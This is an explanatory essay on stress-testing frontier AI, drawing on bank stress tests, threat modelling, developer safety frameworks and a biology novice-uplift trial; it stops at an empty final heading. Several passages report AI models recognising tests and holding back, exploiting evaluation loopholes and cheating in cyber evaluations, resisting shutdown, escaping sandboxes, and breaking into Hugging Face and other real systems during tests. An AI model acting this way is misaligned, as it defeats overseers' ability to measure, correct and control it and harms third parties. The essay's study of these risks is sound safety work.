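# Stress-testing frontier AI for harms that can be anticipated but not eliminated

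## Stress-testing AI and why some risk always remains

A stress test of an AI system puts it under severe but plausible conditions to find out how it could cause serious harm. Companies that build the most capable models run such tests before release, and some governments run their own. Testers try to learn, for example, whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, or whether it would get around the limits its operators have set. Many developers argue that no amount of testing can bring the risk to zero, but that people can foresee much of the harm, reduce it, and prepare for the harm that still occurs.

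*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the agents that run on them. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. One example of frontier AI is the model behind a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. One person might ask it for a recipe, while another might have it work on a company's accounts.

The other basic terms are older than AI, and a garden swimming pool can illustrate them. The deep water is a *hazard*, a potential source of harm. The *downside risk* is the probability and severity of that harm, leaving aside any benefits. For the pool, that means how likely a child is to fall in and how badly the child would be hurt, regardless of how much the family enjoys swimming. A fence with a self-closing gate is a *safeguard*, a measure that makes the harm less likely or less severe. For an AI model, safeguards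 include training it to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring how people use it. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains with the fence in place, because somebody will eventually prop the gate open. A *stress test* would have an agile eight-year-old try to get past the fence, with a garden chair within reach and an adult supervising.

Much of this vocabulary comes from product safety. *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, advises people who draft safety standards for products and services. It was published by two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, and defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". The first edition's definition was "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", and both wordings leave room for some risk. According to the guide, all products contain hazards and therefore carry some residual risk. It recommends writing "protective helmet" instead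 of "safety helmet", because readers tend to take the word "safety" as a promise that nothing can go wrong. The guide defines tolerable risk by the current values of society, so deciding what is tolerable requires judgement as well as measurement.

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prefer Guide 51 to the more general standard ISO 31000 as a guide for AI. ISO 31000 uses "risk" to cover opportunities as well as losses, whereas Guide 51 uses it only for harm.

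### What bank supervisors learned

The public knows the phrase "stress test" largely from banking. In a bank stress test, testers take a hypothetical scenario, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and estimate how it would affect a bank's loans and its capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *European Bank Stress Tests* (2011), supervisors usually keep the results for individual banks confidential. During the financial crisis, some began to publish them, hoping to calm investors who no longer knew which banks to trust.

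By May 2009, the United States had stress-tested its 19 largest bank holding companies at the same time. In *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, reported that the 19 firms could lose about another $600 billion over two years in the adverse scenario. Ten of them needed larger capital buffers and together still had to raise $75 billion. Bernanke called the exercise a "what-if", not a forecast. He also listed risks that the supervisors had left out, including those to liquidity, a bank's ability to get cash when its creditors want it.

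Europe's 2011 bank stress test also left out liquidity. It assessed whether 91 banks would each keep core capital of at least 5% of risk-weighted assets through a two-year downturn. The European Banking Authority's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011), published on 15 July, reported that eight banks fell short, by a total of €2.5 billion. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian lender, passed with a ratio above 10% even in the adverse scenario, and the European Court of Auditors later noted that it had ranked 13th of the 91. On 10 October, less than three months after the results, Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to break up Dexia and to guarantee up to €90 billion of its financing.

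The testers may well have calculated Dexia's capital correctly. But their scenario assumed that no EU government would default on its debt, and they raised the banks' cost of funding without asking whether banks might lose access to funding altogether. The government debt crisis then worsened and caused a liquidity crisis at Dexia, its second since 2008, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Ad Hoc Capital Injections*. All of this could have been imagined in July. The European Banking Authority had written that its scenario did not aim to capture all potential shocks, and that a deeper debt crisis could put pressure on banks' funding. There had also been a specific warning about Dexia in April 2011, when the trustee monitoring the bank after its first rescue found its ratio of stable funding below the required 40%, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 28 December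 2012* (2014).

Officials disagreed about what the episode meant. Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011) reports the European Commission's argument that debt markets had deteriorated since July, so Dexia's pass did not discredit the test. City A.M.'s *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt* reports that Andrea Enria, who chaired the European Banking Authority, conceded to a parliamentary committee that the tests had failed to reassure markets, especially because of how they treated government debt. The Commission's defence is fair, but it implies a limit that also matters for AI, which is that a pass is evidence of little beyond the scenarios tested and the conditions at the time.

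### The argument for testing what nobody can make risk-free

The case for stress-testing frontier AI has five premises:

1. Nobody can prove a system with open-ended uses harmless.
2. Companies and states will go on developing such systems.
3. People can describe many of the serious harms in advance.
4. Describing those harms and testing for them lowers the risk.
5. Developers lack some of the information, independence and authority that the work requires, so governments must take part.

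Nobody can list every use of a frontier model the way a helmet maker can list most kinds of impact, so any test covers only a sample of uses. A model accepts almost any request in ordinary language, and, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, what it can do depends on the prompt, the tools it has and the software around it. The heads of the leading companies acknowledge how little they know. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote in a July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, that advances are outpacing understanding. These remarks show that nobody can prove the systems harmless now, not that nobody ever could. That is enough for the argument, because companies are deciding now what to release.

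The claim that AI development will continue is a forecast about human choices. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity is entering a passage "both turbulent and inevitable". Hassabis describes an intense commercial and geopolitical race. Spending also supports the forecast, as analysts expected US capital spending on AI to exceed $600 billion in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Rivalry between states is another reason to expect development to continue. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic researchers put the odds that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity in the double digits. It also gives a reason governments still hold back, which is that slowing American companies risks giving China an advantage. But some of the people who make this forecast could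 do a lot to stop it coming true. Hassabis accepts that a future standards body might coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies, so "inevitable" is probably too strong.

The claim that people can describe many harms beforehand has good support. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as disruption of the labour market. Hassabis names cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control over systems that improve themselves. Guide 51 offers the useful concept of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that follows from predictable human behaviour. Developers could apply this concept much more than they do. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically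 list the ways people might misuse their systems. Writing a danger down is also only a start. In Dexia's case, the European testers had described the funding problem but did not test for it.

Testing can lower risk only if somebody acts on the results or in anticipation of them. European banks raised about €50 billion of capital, net, in the first four months of 2011, partly to do well in the coming stress test. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is decent evidence that tests change what developers do, but weaker evidence that less harm followed, since nobody knows what would have happened without the safeguards. The same report describes models that increasingly distinguish tests from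 real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testing could miss a dangerous ability. A false pass may be worse than no test if it makes people less careful.

The bank tests are most instructive on the last premise, that developers cannot do this alone. In the European test, banks calculated their own results. Fifteen people at the European Banking Authority, ten of them on loan from national bodies, reviewed the data for all 91 banks, and the European Court of Auditors found that the authority lacked both the staff and the mandate to make the exercise reliable. The American banks also submitted their own estimates, but more than 150 examiners and analysts spent ten weeks challenging them, with access that only supervisors had. The Treasury also stood ready to supply capital to any bank that could not raise it.

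AI developers have similar gaps. Governments hold much of the knowledge about weapons, which is presumably one reason Hassabis wants federal agencies and the US national laboratories to help test models in areas that bear on national security. A company racing its rivals also has an interest in its own model passing the tests, and it cannot stop a rival from releasing a model.

Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who lead the main AI companies, all want outsiders to examine frontier models before public release. Hassabis proposes a standards body under federal oversight, modeled on the industry-funded body that polices Wall Street brokers. Developers would at first share models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and would later have to pass its tests to sell in the United States. Amodei, writing in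 June 2026, compares frontier models to airplanes and would let the government block or reverse a release. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, told NDTV Profit that every technology has risks and that regulating AI cannot be the job of any one company or country.

Agreement among fierce competitors counts for something, but it should count for less than agreement among disinterested people. Under Hassabis's plan, industry would provide most of the new body's money, and the companies would initially be consulted on the tests their models have to pass.

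Two groups reject the argument from opposite sides. Some hold that nobody should build a system that can't be made safe. The European Conservative's *Top Scientist* reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell has called it a "total dereliction of duty" for governments to let companies play Russian roulette with humanity. Others hold that governments should not regulate speculative harms. The Trump administration has taken a similar position, publicly resisting "an FDA for AI" (a regulator like the one that approves medicines) for fear of stifling innovation.

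### The evidence dilemma

Both objections reflect a disagreement about how much evidence a government needs before it acts. Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, such as a compulsory test that no longer suits newer models. If it waits for conclusive data, the harm may occur before it acts.

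The United States experienced this in the summer of 2026. Axios describes how the administration, which had publicly championed deregulation, twice improvised regulation because it feared cyberattacks, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Waiting can be seen as a mistake here, because officials had to make rules in a hurry, or as the right choice, because they were responding to a concrete danger rather than a guess. Amodei changed his position as the evidence grew, writing that transparency rules no longer suffice because "now the risks are clearly here".

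Stress tests ease the dilemma by producing some evidence before anyone gets hurt, but they do not remove it, because the results are often ambiguous and somebody has to decide what they mean. In the biological weapons tests of 2025, for example, the finding "we could not rule it out" is a reason to add safeguards if the developer has to show that the model is safe, but no obstacle to release if critics have to show that it is dangerous.

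Stress-testing begins with a list of possible harms and an account of how each could happen. Testers then measure whether the model has the abilities each harm requires and how it behaves when it has the chance to do damage, taking care that the test itself does none. They use the results to judge what could happen in real use, including harms too rare to show up in a test, and the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside evaluators check the work, and the law may impose duties or allow a regulator to stop a release. Developers and governments also prepare for harms that everyone has missed.

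## Listing what could go wrong before it happens

To test whether a model could help someone make a weapon, a tester has to know who that person might be, what they would have to do, and which of those steps the model could make easier. A *threat model* lays this out step by step for one particular harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, prefers the term "risk pathway" because "threat" suggests an attacker, and some AI harms involve none.

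Chin breaks each harm down into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For weapons of mass destruction, the hazard is a model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of a dangerous agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. An ability can be a hazard even if it also helps medical researchers, just as deep water in a swimming pool is a hazard even though swimmers want it. Most threat modelling work focuses on the steps between the hazard and the event.

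### From a worry to a test

A team can begin with existing lists. Ziosi and colleagues name several taxonomies (organised catalogues) of AI risks, as well as MITRE's ATLAS, which covers the tactics attackers use against AI systems. A taxonomy reminds people of risks outside their own specialty, but it can look complete when it isn't.

Incident records, such as the AI Incident Database, add only harms that have already happened. Many rely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that drew the most attention and miss others that were more likely or worse.

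Expert workshops can go further because participants are free to imagine failures. In a hazard and operability study, for example, a team applies words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a system. Suppose a second AI model reviews each of an agent's actions before the agent carries it out. For "no", the team might consider a reviewer that has crashed, for "less", one that checks only every tenth action, and for "more", one that raises so many false alarms that staff start to ignore it. Ziosi and colleagues caution that engineers developed such methods for systems with clear boundaries and predictable behaviour, which a general-purpose model lacks.

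Engineers then often draw the causes and effects as a tree. A *fault tree* starts from the harm and works backward. For a small child to drown in the garden pool, the gate must be open and the adults must be looking elsewhere. The gate may be open because the latch broke or because somebody propped it. Removing either condition joined by an "and" prevents the harm, but the family has to deal with every branch joined by an "or", since a new latch doesn't stop somebody from propping the gate. An *event tree* starts from a first mishap, such as a toddler walking through the gate, and works forward. It branches on whether an adult notices and whether the child can swim, and each path ends in a different outcome, from a fright to a death.

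A fault tree for AI misuse might show that a dangerous answer reaches a user only if the model has the knowledge, its refusal training fails, and monitoring misses the exchange. If the two safeguards each fail once in 100 attempts, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But a single trick, such as putting the request into code, may defeat both, in which case the true rate could be close to one in 100. The tree shows the team that they need to look for such a trick, although it won't identify one.

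Next, the team picks out the steps where the model itself could make a difference and writes tests for them. For example, under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy on severe risks, OpenAI divides the making of a biological weapon into five stages, from idea to release. It tests whether a model provides critical information at each stage, including help troubleshooting laboratory work. The framework also sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which OpenAI has said it will add safeguards. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer.

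Meta starts from the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent and maps the paths that lead to each. One such outcome is an automated break-in to a well-defended company network, which could become possible if a model can solve complex hacking exercises as well as a professional. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed the safety frameworks of 12 developers, which are published policies on which risks the developers test for and how they use the results. Only Meta and xAI had published concrete scenarios or causal pathways.

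### An attack in numbers

A threat model with probabilities also shows how much a test can reveal. Suppose some kind of attack has three stages, in which the attackers must work out a method, make what they need, and carry out the attack before anyone stops them. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Can a test of the model inform it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 20 | 40 | No |
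| Chance of working out a method | 0.1 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Chance of then making what they need | 0.2 | 0.2 | Partly, through an expensive laboratory study |
| Chance of then carrying out the attack | 0.1 | 0.1 | Hardly |
| Successful attacks per year | 0.04 | 0.24 | |

Without AI, 20 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 gives 0.04 successful attacks a year, or one every 25 years. With AI, 40 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 gives 0.24, or about one every four years. The rate rises sixfold because twice as many people try and the model makes each of them three times as likely to find a method.

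Testers could measure the threefold increase in success by giving some volunteers the model and others only a search engine, setting both groups a harmless task of similar difficulty, and comparing how many succeed. A study in a real laboratory, which OpenAI lists among its deeper checks, could show whether the model also helps people make things. But no test of the model can show how many people will attempt an attack, since that depends on their motives and on whether they have heard that the model helps. With the same test result, the rate would be 0.12 if there were only 20 attempts a year and 1.2 if there were 200.

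The multiplication is also correct only if the 0.2 for the middle stage stays the same with AI. That figure describes people who worked out a method unaided and were presumably skilled. A helpful model lets less skilled people reach that stage, and more of them may fail there. If the figure fell to 0.1, the rate with AI would be 0.12 instead of 0.24, which is still three times the rate without AI.

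To estimate the risk, a developer would therefore have to track changes outside the model, such as attackers growing more skilled, as well as the model itself. Most do not commit to this. Stelling and colleagues gave 10 of the 12 companies a score of 10% or less on whether they track such outside changes. None of the 12 published probability or severity scores for its threat models. Capability thresholds are a rather loose substitute for such estimates, because the same capability can pose very different risks depending on who is trying to use it.

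### What OpenAI tracks and what it leaves out

No developer can test for every harm with equal care. OpenAI gives the closest attention to capabilities whose risks meet five criteria, each of which excludes some risks. It based these criteria partly on Meta's framework.

A risk has to be *plausible*, meaning that somebody can identify a causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm. This excludes a general fear that AI will end badly. The risk also has to be *measurable*, meaning that a test can closely track the potential for harm. Harms that build up over millions of ordinary conversations would be hard to measure this way. Nuclear weapons pose a different problem because much of the knowledge is secret, and OpenAI says that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting.

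OpenAI calls a harm *severe* if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A wave of fraud that cost $5 billion would be far too small to qualify. A harm is *net new* if people could not have brought it about with the tools of 2021, such as an ordinary search engine. An old kind of attack still counts as new if AI makes it possible at a much larger scale, at a much lower cost, or for a less skilled attacker.

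The last criterion is that the harm be *instantaneous or irremediable*, meaning that people feel it at once or have no feasible way to repair it. A slow loss of office jobs would probably fail this test, on the reasoning that society has time to respond, even though it might not do so.

In April 2025, three categories met OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI put five others on a secondary list for further research: nuclear and radiological threats; a model acting for long periods without human direction; a model copying itself and resisting shutdown; undermining safeguards; and "sandbagging", which means performing differently in a test than in real conditions. It dropped persuasion from the framework, arguing that the problem mostly needs society-level solutions. OpenAI said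 that persuasion did not fit the criteria but did not say which ones it failed. Stelling and colleagues object to the same omission for excluded risks in general.

Fortune (2025) reported that the changes split safety experts, some of whom praised the clearer categories. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to dropping persuasion and demoting autonomous replication. He thinks that defending only against moves one can lay out in detail is doomed to fail. The criteria are sensible for deciding what to test, since a tester needs a path to harm and something to measure, but they are less suitable for deciding what deserves concern, because the most dangerous abilities may be ones nobody yet knows how to measure.

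The European Union chose a slightly different list. Its Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, names four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. According to Chin, the factors behind that choice include how fast a harm unfolds, whether it cascades, how hard it is to reverse, and whether its impact is asymmetric. Most of these resemble OpenAI's criteria, but Chin's list has no counterpart to "measurable", which may help explain why the European list includes manipulation and OpenAI's doesn't.

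OpenAI now has to cover both. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for meeting its legal obligations in Europe and California, addresses all four European risks. It also uses a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. But OpenAI sets no graded thresholds for manipulation, as it does for the other three risks. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests beforehand. Its thresholds for loss of control are also exploratory, apart from those for self-improvement. The law has added to the risks OpenAI must address, but a risk can be listed for some time before anyone has a good test for it.

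### How a list from 2023 held up

One way to judge this kind of anticipation is to compare an old list of harms with what happened later. *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, had expert reviewers who included both people alarmed about AI and sceptics. It describes seven kinds of harm. Three are harms to society: a degraded information environment, labour market disruption, and bias. Three come from misuse: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and disinformation. The seventh is loss of control, either because people gradually hand over decisions to AI or because AI systems act to reduce human control.

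Several of these deserve little credit as forecasts. Bias was well documented by 2023, and the government cited evidence that AI was already aiding disinformation campaigns. It called the long-term consequences for the information environment highly uncertain. It also reported that IT, finance and law were the sectors most exposed to AI, but exposure concerns which tasks AI could do, so later job losses, or a lack of them, would not show whether the ranking was right. Claims this broad are useful for designing tests, but almost nothing that happened by late 2026 could have proved them wrong.

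The government was more specific about biological weapons. It judged that existing systems had limited impact, expected the risk to grow with near-future models, and noted that studies had not yet shown whether AI added anything to a web search. Bengio and colleagues describe extra safeguards that developers introduced in 2025, which suggest that the forecast of growing capability was about right. But developers added them because they could not rule out a danger, so the safeguards are little evidence of how many people are trying to use models for biological weapons.

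Cyberattacks are the clearest example of a harm that was successfully predicted. In 2023, AI agents often got stuck in loops, and models gave hackers only limited help. The government nevertheless expected attacks to become faster and larger, and thought future systems might carry them out autonomously. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

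The government had given no date for autonomous attacks, so Astra was neither early nor late by the government's account. But the ability seems to have arrived sooner than OpenAI had planned for. In April 2025, OpenAI had no model at the Critical level in any category and expected to update its framework again before it built one. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached that level. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company was still rewriting the framework at the time and had paused some of its training.

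Loss of control is harder to score. The government called it a "hypothetical and hotly disputed risk" and said existing systems lacked the capabilities to pose a significant danger. By late 2026, there had been nothing like the permanent loss of control that some experts feared, but models had begun to act outside their limits in ways that affected third parties. The most visible case came in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic then found evidence of its own models breaching real-world systems during evaluations.

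The 2023 list did not cover how this happened. The government did not consider that a test could itself cause a danger, although it discussed at length how tests could miss one. It also did not discuss models that recognise a test and behave differently, though it mentioned that models could keep up a lie in simple deception games. OpenAI came closer in its 2025 framework, where it warned that a model able to escape its sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. That warning was mainly about OpenAI's own oversight, whereas the victim in July was another company.

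A single paper is weak evidence about foresight in general, but the pattern makes sense. It is much easier to name a type of harm, such as an autonomous cyberattack, than to predict the chain of events that will cause it, and testers need to know that chain. A team with "cyberattack" on its list in 2023 would have thought of criminals using the model, and might well have guarded against them while leaving its own tests connected to the internet.

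### Harms that are on nobody's list

An attack with an AI-assisted biological weapon is a known harm of unknown probability. Experts can debate each number used to estimate that probability and improve their estimates as evidence comes in. They can't do this for a harm that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides possible catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but that have not yet occurred, and those that nobody has imagined.

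The difference matters for the arithmetic of risk. Carpenter and colleagues begin with a simple model from insurance, in which the total loss over a period *t* is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes in the period and each Z is the loss from one of them. In the invented example above, N averages 0.24 a year. If each successful attack killed 1,000 people on average, the expected loss would be 240 deaths a year. The analyst may have both figures badly wrong, but at least they are there to correct. An unimagined harm contributes nothing to the sum, which amounts to assuming that its probability is zero.

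Developers promise to do very little to identify risks in advance. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the safety organisation SaferAI, scored each developer's framework from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for identifying risks was 16%, and no company scored above 10% for finding new kinds of risk. Amazon and G42 suggested that red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, might reveal new risks. NVIDIA said that it might test for "emerging risks", but none of these companies described a process for finding them.

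These scores measure written promises, and the companies' actual practice may be better. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022 but earned no credit for it because the reviewers counted only what was in the frameworks. They also assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. Google DeepMind (2025) says that its risk assessments include "systematic risk identification", but its announcement doesn't explain what that involves. A benchmark borrowed from nuclear power will also make any young industry look bad. Still, a near-zero score across 12 companies is hard to attribute to strict marking, since the same reviewers gave scores of 75% or more on many other criteria.

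OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of 2023, the first version of its policy, described a dedicated workstream for "unknown unknowns", which would identify new categories of risk as they emerged. The less ambitious 2025 version provides for periodic reviews of the tracked categories, and for further reviews when OpenAI learns something significant. Such reviews let OpenAI respond to news about a risk, which is easier than finding the risk first.

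Carpenter and colleagues propose making this search routine. One team would write detailed stories of catastrophes that have never happened, and a separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. The US government already asks insurers to make such estimates for terrorism. In one exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta on a particular Tuesday morning, with the wind from the southwest. This detail forces insurers to work out which of their policies would pay. Carpenter and colleagues want the two teams to be independent, presumably so that the people who invent a vivid story do not also decide how probable it is. They expect underwriting to calm some fears and raise others.

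In their mathematical model, inventing and assessing scenarios gives better estimates than relying on past events alone, provided it does not take too many resources. The result depends on the model's assumptions, and nobody can measure how many harms the writers failed to imagine. A more modest step would be to learn from surprises in existing tests. When a red team finds a model doing something that no threat model predicted, the developer could add that behavior to its list and write a test for it. All 12 companies scored 10% or less on this practice too.

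## Measuring dangerous capabilities and the strength of safeguards

Once a threat model shows where an AI model could help an attacker, testers need to find out whether it can. A *capability evaluation* measures what the model can do, usually with its safeguards reduced or removed. Testers evaluate the safeguards separately. A developer needs both results, because the same model is far more dangerous with weak safeguards than with strong ones.

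### From a feared harm to a score

Testers can't let a model attack a real power station, so they begin with harmless substitute tasks that need similar skills. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built simulated computer networks and measures how far an agent gets through a long series of attack steps. For biology, testers can ask written questions about laboratory problems or have the model write a procedure for a safe experiment. Each substitute leaves something out. A simulated network may have no security staff watching it, and a good written procedure doesn't show that anyone could follow it.

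To measure dangerous capabilities, testers need a version of the model that does not refuse. Otherwise, a model that can answer but refuses gets the same score as one that can't. Some testers use a "helpful-only" version, which lacks refusal training, and switch off the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

Testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, a step called *elicitation*. They might reword the instructions, give the model a search engine and a code editor, let it work for longer, or train it further on similar tasks. This step is easy to skimp on because it costs money and a half-hearted attempt makes the model look safer.

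A raw score means little without a human baseline. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, UK AISI grades cyber tasks by the experience they require, from less than a year for an apprentice to more than ten years for an expert. It also compares model-written laboratory procedures with the work of PhD-level experts. Models' success rate on the apprentice tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

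The developer also has to compare the result with its own capability threshold, which is often defined in terms of something the test didn't measure. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology concerns how much a model helps a novice, whereas beating a virologist in a written exam shows how much the model knows. Someone has to judge how far the exam result is evidence that the model would help a novice.

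Finally, the testers report what they found. More than 100 researchers, company staff and officials took part in a scientific meeting in Singapore in May 2026. The resulting consensus document recommends that testers report the score along with the model version, the test environment, how they elicited the model's capabilities, what counted as success, and the assumptions that connect the result to a real danger. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether a low score means that the model lacks the capability or that the test failed to detect it.

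### Why a score is a lower bound

A test can show that a model is able to complete a task, but a model that fails might still succeed with different instructions or tools, or with more computing power. The Singapore participants therefore treat the worst result in a test as a lower bound on the worst that the model could do. They concluded that established methods cannot estimate a model's worst case with high confidence.

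Test results can depend heavily on how much computing power an agent is allowed to use. Testers usually cap this amount, partly to save money. UK AISI raised the caps in a 2026 study, *More compute, more capability*, and found that this changed the agents' measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and how fast frontier AI appeared to be advancing. A government that relied on the capped tests would have misjudged both the danger and the time left to prepare for it.

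Repeated attempts have a similar effect. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that a model finds a working attack on a computer system in 5% of attempts. A tester who runs it once will probably see a failure. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

which comes to about 92% for 50 attempts. A criminal who can run the model 50 times overnight, and can see at once which attempt worked, has a much more capable tool than the single test suggested. The calculation is less alarming for biology, where each attempt may take weeks of laboratory work and it can be hard to tell what went wrong.

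Some abilities that tests miss before a model's release may only appear later. People use a model for months or years and build better tools for it. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, anyone with enough computing power can also train it further. Developers can allow for this by testing again after release and by adding safeguards before a model reaches the threshold. They have to guess how large a margin to leave, since nobody knows what techniques people will invent.

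A score can also be too high. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that finds the answer in a file the testers forgot to remove may get credit for a break-in it never performed. Testers therefore have to read the record of what the agent did before treating a success as real. They also have to consider that a model might recognise a test and hold back.

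### Ability, help and harm

Three claims about a dangerous capability are easy to confuse: that the model can do a task, that it helps a person do the task, and that harm becomes more likely. Testers call the help a person gets *uplift*.

A model may answer many questions about viruses correctly and still be little use to a novice who asks the wrong questions and can't spot a wrong answer. Even when a model does provide uplift, the amount of harm also depends on how many people try and on the stages where the model doesn't help, as in the three-stage attack described earlier. Capability, uplift and harm are more closely linked in cyberattacks, because an agent that can break into a network by itself doesn't need a skilled user, whereas in biology someone still has to do the lab work.

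The British government said in its December 2025 announcement of the *Frontier AI Trends Report* that AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been out of reach. The best public evidence on the second claim is more ambiguous.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience and attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Seventy-seven, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that screen for dangerous biology. The other 76 could use only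 the internet, with AI tools blocked.

The participants worked on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The core steps were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Staff taught everyone laboratory safety but gave no other scientific instruction. Participants received only a goal for each task and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The people who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

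| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Experts' and forecasters' prediction for the core sequence | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI made no detectable difference on the main measure, but almost everyone failed, so the trial provided little evidence about uplift on the full sequence. The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling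 of the odds.

Participants who had AI did better on the finer measures. They completed the cell task about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing how few people had succeeded. They estimate that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI models tested probably helped novices a little, and a large average effect on such tasks is unlikely.

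How people used the models may explain some of the gap between exam scores and laboratory results. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, mistakes that an expert might have noticed. About 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a picture for it to examine. People who used AI more did no better on the cell task.

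Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Newer models are more capable, and a determined attacker might learn to use them better than students with four hours of training. But Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

Other researchers have tested novices only on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answer biology questions over two months, while 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did longer coding tasks. Studies like this can cover many more topics than a laboratory trial. They show whether a model helps people find and use information, but not whether a novice could do the laboratory work without contaminating cells.

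### When the tests run out

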